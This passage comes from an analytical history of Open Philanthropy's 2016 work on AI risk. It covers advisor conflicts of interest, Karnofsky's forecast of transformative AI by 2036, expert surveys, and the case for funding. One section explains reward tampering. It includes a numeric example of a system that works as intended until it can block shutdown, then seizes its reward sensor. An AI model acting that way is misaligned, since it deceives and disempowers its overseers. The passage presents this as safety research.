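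This is a good reason to let friends suggest ideas, since a project's promise doesn't depend on who suggested it. It is a weaker reason to let the same friends judge whether an idea is good. People from Karnofsky's circle of friends had brought him the subject of AI risk, and others who had joined the circle helped him decide how seriously to take it. The essay also said it would be a bad sign if no experts at all agreed with Open Philanthropy about a topic. A funder whose friends include experts can easily meet that minimum standard.

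The main objection is that people who share sources and assumptions also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose several researchers estimate the same quantity, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same papers and talk mostly to one another. The average of n such estimates is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1)) independent ones. Three such researchers count as 1.5 independent ones, six as about 1.7, and a hundred as slightly less than two. If the three newcomers to the 2016 meeting thought much as the original advisors did, adding them improved the evidence very little. Nobody measured how closely the six people's errors were correlated, but all six were early in their careers, and Open Philanthropy had chosen them.

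Karnofsky made a related criticism of surveys about the future of AI. He suspected that respondents were unusually enthusiastic about the technology and therefore expected it too soon. The same could be true of young researchers who had chosen careers in machine learning and were willing to spend months discussing how it might transform the world.

People in this network criticized one another's work, which is some evidence against a simple echo chamber, but they could criticize MIRI's methods and still share its belief that advanced AI is dangerous. That shared belief made the cause a priority. Neither Amodei nor Steinhardt began as a follower of MIRI. Amodei had argued against Tallinn's case for AI safety research in 2011, and Steinhardt had disagreed with Yudkowsky about testing in 2013. Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy arranged a fairly extensive review of five of MIRI's best papers and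 gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research.

### The safeguards and their limits

The April 2016 essay described several protections against bias. Staff would tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, seek out opposing views and the best counterarguments, and ask how friendship might be distorting their judgment. They would also consult colleagues without such ties. Where practical, key staff members would understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends.

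Open Philanthropy looked for opposing views on AI, including through 25 conversations in early 2016 with researchers it did not know well. Some of the other protections were harder to apply. Every grant needed approval from Tuna and Karnofsky, so when the friendship was Karnofsky's, disclosing it told only Tuna something new. She has said that she trusted her colleagues' judgment about AI. Many staff were also part of the effective altruism community, which made it harder to find a colleague who knew the subject and was outside the circle. Karnofsky also could not fully judge the technical questions, as he had found when comparing his intuitions with the advisors'.

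The overlap was greatest in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano were both researchers at OpenAI and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organizations that best fit what it wanted in an industry partner, and said that this view relied largely on its technical advisors. Its staff also spoke to several other AI laboratories and safety organizations before making the grant.

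Readers know about these relationships because Open Philanthropy published them on the grant page. Five months later, in August 2017, it stopped publishing most such disclosures. It also removed most earlier ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that helped explain a grant. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, grant investigators must still report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. Open Philanthropy gave the privacy of its staff and grantees as one reason for the change. That concern is legitimate, but the change made it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the people supporting a grant had reached their views independently.

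### Trusting individuals

Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people a lot of influence. In the April 2016 essay, Karnofsky argued that a compromise among many people with different perspectives would probably be reasonable and defensible, but was unlikely to be extraordinarily good. He compared the organization to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in how the leaders see the world can change the whole investment strategy.

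In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) explained the model with a hypothetical grant for research on malaria treatments. A donor could evaluate the proposed research personally, but would know relatively little about malaria. The donor could instead have a panel score every proposal, as the US National Institutes of Health often does. This would guard against favoritism but leave less room for unusual ideas. Karnofsky preferred to find a specialist whose judgment he trusted and defer to that person on much of the detail.

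He recognized that the method depended on choosing the right people, which he found very hard. He knew of no good way to evaluate someone except by working with them for a long time. He also warned that someone trusted this much may make decisions "based on e.g. relationships rather than merit". He and Tuna used the 50-40-10 rule to keep testing their confidence in program officers.

The ideal program officer would make the decisions Karnofsky and Tuna would make if they had more time and expertise. Hiring this way helps donors delegate without losing control of their goals, but it also favors people who already think as the donors do. Karnofsky did not want to hire only people who fully shared Open Philanthropy's approach, because that would have left too few candidates.

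In criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, Open Philanthropy chose the cause, hired a specialist and aimed to let that person set the strategy. Karnofsky, who led the organization, was more involved in AI. He had been thinking about it since 2007, argued publicly for making it a priority, and then worked on it alongside Dewey. His judgment therefore mattered more in AI than in causes where he deferred to a program officer.

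*Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* is Karnofsky's 2024 announcement that he was changing jobs. Moskovitz wrote on its page that the couple's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, and he singled out farm animal welfare and AI as areas that "other advisors likely wouldn't have mentioned". This claim is specific and comes from one of the two donors, though people tend to be generous in farewell messages.

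As of 2026, Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that he, Daniela Amodei, Olah and others founded after leaving OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

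## The May 2016 estimate of at least a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036

On May 6, 2016, Karnofsky wrote that, based on what he had learned from the advisors, there was at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop "transformative AI" within the next 20 years. He said that without this belief, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have given it such a high priority.

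### Two definitions

Karnofsky began by asking what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether progress in any cause could compare with them. The largest US policy changes his staff had discussed might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought the agricultural and industrial revolutions had changed civilization on a larger scale, and that AI might do so too. He therefore defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

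This left a lot to the reader's judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would be transformative if at least one of these things were true:

- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, without human help and at about the cost of hiring people.
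- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI became advanced enough to be the main cause of such a transition.

Karnofsky based the forecast on the detailed definition, which he hoped would help people judge later whether transformative AI had arrived. The test about jobs is the easiest to apply, because an observer could compare machines with workers occupation by occupation. The tests about science and AI-centered technology depend on what historians eventually say caused a transition, so the answer might not be clear for decades. He thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely, but not necessarily, meet the rough one too. For instance, machines might be able to do most jobs while laws stopped employers from using them.

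Other writers used narrower terms. Both "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" refer to a machine that matches or surpasses people in almost every intellectual field. Müller and Bostrom's survey of researchers used "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Any of these machines would probably pass the test about jobs unless it cost far more than human workers. But a system with only a few superhuman abilities could also be transformative. A program that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could not run a shop or teach a class.

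The forecast is easier to fulfill because "transformative AI" covers more than machines that could do most jobs. Suppose there was a 7 percent chance of such machines by 2036, and a further 4 percent chance that only narrower systems would transform the world by then. The total would be 11 percent, though neither chance alone reaches 10 percent. Karnofsky had a good reason to include narrower systems, since they might bring large benefits and dangers of their own. But the probability of the machine Bostrom feared could have been much lower than Karnofsky's estimate.

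Many readers also underestimated the size of the change he had in mind. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, explained that people confused transformative AI with the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular phrase for a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He also wrote that the effects of AI would not all have to appear by the deadline. Developments in AI might only make them nearly inevitable by then, as the later effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been by 1810. This is a reasonable way to think about history, but it makes the forecast harder to score, because people would have to agree that a transition was coming before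 they had seen most of it.

### What "at least 10 percent" meant

Karnofsky believed the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10 percent. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also produce an estimate of at least 10 percent. He was highly confident that such an investigation would put the probability at 1 percent or more.

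A consistent forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates that more research might produce. If research has an 80 percent chance of leading to an estimate of 15 percent and a 20 percent chance of leading to one of 5 percent, today's estimate should be 13 percent. Someone who is fairly confident that research will not lower their estimate below 10 percent will therefore usually have a best guess somewhat above 10 percent, but Karnofsky gave only the lower limit.

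He also warned that predicting the date of transformative AI might be "an entirely futile exercise", because the time scale was long, the concepts were vague, and nobody had published a detailed analysis. He thought the only defensible position was very high uncertainty, but he did not think that uncertainty required a very low probability.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Some prominent researchers thought advanced AI was very far away. Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off. Karnofsky found no systematic argument for this view and preferred surveys to brief public remarks.

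He relied on Muehlhauser to find the best survey. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) rejected most surveys because the respondents were mainly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had been chosen without an objective rule. The only group that avoided all three problems was the TOP100, the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them in May 2013 and described the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked each person to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. Twenty-nine of the 100 replied.

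| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50 percent | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90 percent | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The mean dates are later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raise the mean. The median and mean dates for a 10 percent chance both fall before 2036. A straight line between the 10 and 50 percent dates gives a chance by 2036 of about 28 percent using the medians and about 12 percent using the means. High-level machine intelligence is mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI, so these figures, if anything, understate the chance Karnofsky was estimating.

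The sample was small, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 randomly chosen nonrespondents to reply, and only two did. Both gave earlier dates than the mean and median, which is slight evidence that the survey had not missed a large group of skeptics. Müller and Bostrom also excluded answers of "never" from the averages. Across all the groups they surveyed, 16.5 percent of respondents chose "never" for the 90 percent date, but only about 1 percent did for the 10 percent date, so the omission hardly affects the figure Karnofsky used.

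Karnofsky mainly objected that the respondents had probably answered off the top of their heads, instead of dividing the problem into parts or modeling how the field might develop, as good forecasters usually do. Besides the bias toward enthusiasts, he worried that some respondents might expect AI too late because they were extrapolating from years when the field had little money. Companies had started several large AI laboratories since 2010, and OpenAI's funders alone had committed $1 billion. An average also weights every respondent equally, so it would miss a small group whose method was about to succeed. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. About 48 percent chose cognitive science and 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, the basis of the deep learning methods that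 impressed Karnofsky in 2016.

The choice of survey made a large difference. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 41 percent of the 123 respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought they never would. Muehlhauser excluded this poll because attendance at a conference is not an objective test of expertise, and the question set a higher bar for machines than Müller and Bostrom's did. Both reasons are fair, but a reader who saw only the TOP100 figures would not know that so many people close to the field were doubtful.

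*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment (2017)* criticized Müller and Bostrom's full sample of 170, whose largest group was people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky had avoided this problem by using only the TOP100.

The strongest survey evidence against early dates came from Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016 he asked 193 Fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent answered "never". Etzioni presented the results as refuting Bostrom. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential (*Yes,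 We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*).

These answers conflict with Karnofsky's estimate less than they seem. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, without asking for probabilities, so a researcher who saw a 15 percent chance of it within 25 years would sensibly choose "more than 25 years". Superintelligence is also much harder to achieve than transformative AI. But the large share who answered "never" counts against Karnofsky's remark that he had met very few people who thought transformative AI highly unlikely within the next few centuries, since the people he met may not have been typical.

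A larger survey of researchers later in 2016 gave a median date of 2057 for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, according to AI Impacts, compared with 2035 to 2050 in previous surveys. The disagreement among respondents was more striking than this change. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular among effective altruists, pointed out that several experts considered strong AI practically certain by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100. Karnofsky therefore had good reason to reject a confident "no" based on the surveys, but much weaker grounds for any particular number.

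### Comparing computers with the brain

The other public evidence concerned hardware. Forecasters estimated how much computation the human brain performs and extended the trend in computer prices to estimate when a machine of equal power would be affordable. The results varied widely. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that such a machine already cost about $3 an hour. Another suggested that sometime between 2027 and 2055 an AI might compete with a person who earned $100 an hour. A third put the date between 2042 and 2087.

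Muehlhauser gave these calculations very little weight because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. For example, computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain years earlier, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and worked with others to build a home in the wild.

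The comparison was still a useful check, because an early date would have been more doubtful if even the fastest affordable computers had been many decades from matching the brain's power. Karnofsky concluded from Muehlhauser's review that computers might already have reached that level and had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. Hardware might therefore not be a barrier, but this did not show that anyone would know how to use it to build transformative AI.

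### The record of deep learning

Karnofsky put more weight on recent progress in deep learning. The clearest example was ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. A program fails on a photograph if the correct label is not among its five best guesses. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. Much of the improvement came in 2012, when a deep network cut the error rate by 9.4 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in a typical year.

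Speech recognition advanced in a similar way. On a standard set of recorded telephone calls, the error rate in 2011 was about 24 percent with older methods and about 16 percent with deep networks. By 2015 it was about 8 percent. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four of five games. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could debate how surprising this was, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had used.

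These results showed that machines could match people at certain narrow tasks, but Karnofsky was more interested in whether one method could work for many tasks. In 2015 a deep learning system reached roughly human-level scores on many Atari video games without special adjustments for each game. The learning method was general, but the researchers trained a separate copy of the system on each game, so no single copy had learned to play them all. Researchers were also using related methods to describe pictures, translate phrases and answer questions, though usually not yet as well as people could.

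This was relevant to a disagreement about how AI would develop. Many people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that every intellectual task would need its own specialized algorithm, so a machine scientist might need separate methods for reading papers, choosing questions and designing experiments. Others thought that a few learning methods, applied repeatedly with small changes, might be enough for nearly every task. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, but he considered it a real possibility that deep learning, together with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would lead to transformative AI.

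Karnofsky's examples could not show how likely that was. Dewey had picked them because they impressed researchers, so the list was bound to look impressive. A fairer test would have compared the tasks where deep learning succeeded with those where it failed. Karnofsky did mention one weakness, that researchers had found it difficult to combine deep learning with logical reasoning.

### The list of core open problems

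The advisors' unpublished document on "core open problems" in AI influenced Karnofsky more than any other evidence. A long and varied list of problems, each needing its own breakthrough, would have made transformative AI within 20 years look very unlikely.

Karnofsky reported that the list was not clearly long, although the researchers might have missed many problems. Several problems might share a solution, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or new discoveries about the brain. He named unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns from unlabeled data, as a problem that might prove very hard. It could slow the whole field down, but he saw no reason to be confident that it would. Taken together, the researchers' estimates suggested at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within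 20 years.

Karnofsky's figure was therefore close to the one his advisors gave him. He had listened to their arguments and compared them with the public evidence rather than simply copying their figure. But the post named only this one problem and gave no individual's estimate, so readers could not tell whether the six people broadly agreed or one or two optimists had raised the overall figure.

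The researchers seem never to have published the document. Neither Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, which reviews the 2016 work on AI, nor his *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* mentions it. It is also missing from Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a later list that includes the May 2016 post. These omissions don't prove that it went unpublished, because most of the researchers did not work for Open Philanthropy and could have published it elsewhere under another title.

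### False alarms in the history of AI

Some people told Karnofsky to discount the forecast because AI researchers had been wrong so often before. Muehlhauser studied this objection by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine more intelligent than any person to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

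Other famous examples were weaker than their reputation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the article contained many other errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50.

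Muehlhauser thought the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Companies were buying them, and one that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Few experts at the time were promising human-level AI. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, when they warned one another that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

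Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one false alarm, and admitted that he and his colleagues might well have believed it. But he thought a single period of excessive optimism was weak evidence against a forecast made more than 40 years later. The early optimists had also made a much bolder claim, because they expected human-level AI to arrive, whereas he gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If people give ten separate events a 10 percent chance each, about nine of those events should not happen.

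That answers the charge that AI researchers are always wrong, but Karnofsky was relying on experts who saw no clear obstacles, and the experts of the 1960s had misjudged theirs. Many early researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could find them by studying chess and then apply them elsewhere. They also thought that learning how people think was a minor problem that would take a matter of years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized their methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser judged him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The researchers hardly responded. Early success had made them underestimate obstacles that a critic outside the field could see.

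In more recent predictions, the median forecast for human-level AI had moved about one year later with each year that passed, and stayed between 10 and 50 years away. Muehlhauser suggested that people with no real idea might choose dates in that range because less than 10 years seems too soon and more than 50 seems overconfident. MIRI's contractors had also collected many of the individual forecasts, about 70 percent of which came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one series of interviews.

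### How much evidence the claim needed

Another objection was that changes as large as the Industrial Revolution are so rare that predicting one requires very strong evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed, but replied that two had occurred in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, and that each had sped up innovation, making another more likely.

Two transitions in 10,000 years give a 0.4 percent chance of one in any 20-year period. One in 300 years gives about 7 percent, but that figure is inflated because the 300-year period begins just before the Industrial Revolution. History alone therefore supports an estimate below 10 percent.

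Karnofsky had a better argument in the surveys, which gave a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving well within the next 200 years. If that chance were spread evenly over 200 years, each 20-year period would receive 9 percent. If AI were equally likely to arrive in any year in which it had not already arrived, the first 20 years would receive about 21 percent. Someone who expects transformative AI eventually but has no idea when would therefore arrive at a figure near 10 percent without knowing anything about deep learning. A skeptic has to argue either that it may never come or that it is less likely to come in the next 20 years than in later 20-year periods. The 2006 and 2016 polls show that a fair number of researchers held the first view, and the unsolved problems in the field gave some support to the second.

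Karnofsky also wanted to show that he did not give 10 percent to every exciting idea. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5 percent or less. He gave an equally low chance to a drug that would be as effective against many cancers as Gleevec, a very successful leukemia treatment, is against its targets. He could name several difficult steps for cultured meat, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval, but no comparable steps for AI.

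This contrast is informative only if serious obstacles to transformative AI would have been visible. People can list the steps needed to produce cultured meat because they know roughly what the process would involve, but nobody knew what transformative AI would require, so the list of obstacles might have been short for that reason. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and thinks the advisors would find no clear obstacle 90 percent of the time if it were that close. If they would also find none 60 percent of the time when transformative AI was further away, their report raises the reader's estimate only to about 7 percent. If they would miss the obstacles only 10 percent of the time, the estimate rises to about 32 percent. The experience of the 1960s favors the 7 percent figure, although researchers in 2016 had far more working systems to learn from.

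Karnofsky recognized part of this problem. He wrote that being unable to prove a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high, and he listed findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems, lower estimates from the advisors, and much later dates in the surveys. Because his investigation could have lowered the estimate, its result should count as some evidence. But he also argued that he knew of no solid justification for a figure below 10 percent. By his own account, no estimate had a solid basis, so the lack of one for a lower figure did little to support 10 percent over, say, 5 percent.

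### What an outsider could check

Karnofsky did not expect the post to convince many readers, because so much of his view came from undocumented conversations. He said which parts of his argument others could verify.

| Part of the argument | Could an outsider check it? | Support for 10 percent by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is possible in principle | Yes, by talking to experts in several fields | Necessary, but unrelated to timing |
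| Surveys and hardware trends | Yes, from public sources | Consistent with the estimate, but based on rough guesses |
| A few general insights might be enough | Partly, by talking to experts | Leaves the estimate open |
| Recent progress in deep learning | Yes, with some technical help | Makes the estimate more plausible |
| The list of core open problems | No | Provided Karnofsky's main reason |

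The parts of the argument that people could check showed that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate, but not that a reader who preferred 3 percent was mistaken. Karnofsky agreed that the surveys and trends alone would not justify his view.

The different kinds of evidence were not fully independent either. Muehlhauser noticed that the hardware calculations agreed closely with expert opinion, but suspected that many experts had based their answers on those calculations. The advisors who judged deep learning's prospects also worked on it, and one of the successes in the post was Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that Amodei had helped build. Karnofsky had also discussed his conclusions in confidence with other AI researchers and saw "few signs that our take is clearly unreasonable". That is a low standard, since a researcher who thought 2 percent was more accurate could still stop short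 of calling 10 percent clearly unreasonable.

It is also unclear how much anyone's estimate depended on the reasons they gave. When Muehlhauser persuaded people to change their minds about one part of their forecast, such as the importance of past failures, their overall estimate rarely moved. He thought the same might be true of his own. He was 70 percent confident that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in 10 to 120 years, but said he might give a noticeably different range if asked again. Past forecasts offered little help in deciding how far to trust such judgments. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to score.

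In 2019 Muehlhauser repeated the claim of at least 10 percent by 2036 and called it "very contentious". Open Philanthropy's staff then began to publish the detailed analysis that the 2016 post had lacked. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain, and Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative system. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson largely set aside the technical details of AI and examined how long other ambitious technologies had taken to develop. Readers could examine and dispute the assumptions in these reports, which they could not do with the advisors' list.

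## The May 2016 case for making AI risk a top priority

Karnofsky gave his reasons for spending money on AI risk in a companion post for Open Philanthropy, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He announced that in 2016 the organization would devote more senior staff time to this cause than to any of its other focus areas. Senior staff time was scarcer than money, and he was not sure the staff would find any very large grants that year. After about a year, they would formally review their progress and reconsider how senior staff spent their time.

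His argument has five steps:

1. There is at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.
2. If it arrives, misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe.
3. Few people are working to prevent this, and other funders leave major gaps.
4. Some useful work is possible now, and money can also increase the number of people able to do more of it later.
5. A large donor should practice hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes.

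Karnofsky listed doubts about each of the first four steps but still thought the cause was a risk worth taking. He said his views were fairly representative of those of the colleagues who worked on it with him.

### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, citing benefits such as better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster scientific research. He thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks. He also expected that as transformative AI approached, many people would see its dangers and work to reduce them.

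He gave the most weight to two kinds of danger. One was misuse, the risk that AI would speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology and that a dictator or terrorist group would get hold of it. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought it might be permanent.

Accident risk included the problem Bostrom and Russell had described, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. Systems might also fail to detect that conditions had changed. Operators might not catch these problems, because harmful behavior can look like a clever solution. Developers racing one another might also skip precautions.

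Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because he expected people to take measures against it. He gave no probability. He had heard widely differing opinions on the question and could imagine changing his own within a year. He was much less alarmed than Tallinn, who in 2011 had put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more.

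Karnofsky gave less weight to job losses. He thought automation could worsen inequality, but expected it to develop gradually enough for people to respond. He also considered it less likely to cause a global catastrophe and somewhat less neglected. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, called the effect on jobs the bigger worry in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. Karnofsky could have accepted that forecast and kept his ranking, because he was looking for potential global catastrophes, and even severe unemployment might not be one.

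Karnofsky concluded that the cause was "something of an outlier" in importance. In his view, the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy cause that they more than made up for a 90 percent chance that the subject would not matter within 20 years. But the remaining 10 percent is only the chance that the technology arrives in that time. A donor also has to consider that it might arrive without a disaster and that grants might make no difference. Karnofsky discussed both possibilities but did not estimate how likely they were.

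### A system that tampers with its reward

Karnofsky used one technical problem to show nonspecialists what research on accidents might involve. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward at intervals. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, received the game score as its reward. It could act only by choosing controller inputs, so it could increase its reward only by playing better.

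A more capable system acting in the real world might also be able to alter the sensor that measures its reward so that it always reports the maximum, and then stop people from repairing the sensor or shutting the system down. This would be a formally correct solution, because the designers built the system to maximize the reward signal.

The system would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the sensor reports up to 10 points a minute, the intended work earns 7, and tampering takes 50 minutes in which the system earns nothing. Over 1,000 minutes, the intended work earns 7,000 points and tampering earns 9,500. If the operators notice and switch the system off after 200 minutes, tampering earns only 1,500. A system that could predict this would earn the most by doing the intended work until it could prevent the shutdown, and then tampering.

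Karnofsky gave a simpler reason why a system could look safe in testing and then fail in use. The behavior might not appear until the system was sophisticated and had enough data about the real world to find the plan and carry it out.

In August 2015 the staff had thought that this kind of tampering might be harmless. The 2016 example is less reassuring because the system must also keep people from interfering. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell applied the same logic to the response that people can always switch a machine off, which he thought was perhaps the most common one among AI researchers. He argued that a superintelligent machine would take steps to prevent this because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

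Researchers would need to design a system that pursues a real goal it can observe only indirectly, instead of a signal it can control. A cleaning robot, for instance, should aim for a clean floor, not a camera image that shows no dirt. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was plausible only with certain kinds of AI. A program that only suggested experiments to scientists might transform the world without being able to reach its own reward sensor.

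### Neglectedness

AI research in general had plenty of money in 2016, but little of it went to reducing potential risks. Elon Musk, who had paid for most of the 2015 grant competition, was now concentrating his time and much of his funding on OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Interested government agencies seemed heavily constrained, and other individual donors gave less or cared about other parts of the problem.

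In 2015 Open Philanthropy had listed five nonprofit or academic groups in the field. Three of them, including Stanford's planned hundred-year study of AI, were too new to have budget figures. The other two were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky believed some existing organizations could use substantially more money.

A later estimate supports his picture. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending on work explicitly meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. The spending total leaves out mainstream research on making software reliable,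 some of which might have helped, and counts each industry researcher at $300,000 a year. Even if the true figure was several times higher, it was a small fraction of the $1 billion that OpenAI's funders had promised for AI research.

Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of the technical problems, but thought their field gave them little incentive to do so. He also wanted institutions with policy expertise to study how governments, companies and scientists should respond if transformative AI came close. AI Impacts estimated that budgets for this second kind of work, called AI strategy, grew by only about 20 percent in 2016, while total spending doubled.

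That rapid growth also weakened the case that AI risk was neglected. Several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and Karnofsky admitted that they might eventually pursue every useful approach and make Open Philanthropy's work unnecessary.

### Tractability

Karnofsky had long thought the cause important and neglected. His biggest reservation was whether anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be more than 100 years away. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much in the meantime that early technical research would almost certainly be irrelevant.

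One reason he changed his mind was the forecast itself. If transformative AI arrives within 20 years, its methods are more likely to resemble those of 2016. For illustration, suppose early research has a 50 percent chance of being relevant in that case and a 5 percent chance if AI takes longer. With a 10 percent chance of early arrival, the research has a 5 percent plus 4.5 percent, or 9.5 percent, chance of being relevant. More than half of that comes from the less likely, early scenario. A donor who expects AI to take longer can therefore still plan mainly for its early arrival.

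The other reason was that people had shown him specific problems to work on. Some were problems that Amodei and Steinhardt had already suggested in 2015, such as learning values from people and handling unfamiliar conditions. Besides these and reward tampering, he listed the following:

- preventing systems from having unreasonably far-reaching effects
- making their decisions easier to understand

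- proving mathematically that a system meets its specification

He came to believe there was a substantial amount of work worth doing whenever transformative AI arrived.

He also argued that grants could be valuable even if the research they funded was not, because they would help a field grow. He thought philanthropy was well suited to this slow work, and Open Philanthropy was already taking a similar approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy. This argument makes the cause harder to evaluate, since a funder can defend almost any failed project by pointing to the people it trained. Karnofsky partly addressed this by adding that field building would go best if those people were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

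He was less sure about policy research. He thought technical research might help indirectly with policy by showing how serious accident risks were. If accidents turned out to be easy to prevent, people could give more attention to misuse.

### What 25 conversations could show

In the two months before the post, the staff contacted AI researchers they did not already know well and tried especially hard to find skeptics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The others were with students or junior researchers at leading institutions.

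The staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. They spoke to "a couple" of highly skeptical researchers, and a few high-profile people they suspected were also highly skeptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers they spoke to had not spent much time on the subject. Those who had views mostly seemed to support Open Philanthropy's goals, and the conversations made the staff slightly more optimistic about the cause.

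The results give little information about how common skepticism was. If "a couple" means two, strong skeptics made up 8 percent of the people who talked. Their share of everyone invited could range from 6 percent, if none of the ten who didn't talk were strong skeptics, to 34 percent, if all ten were. This range applies only to the people the staff chose to contact.

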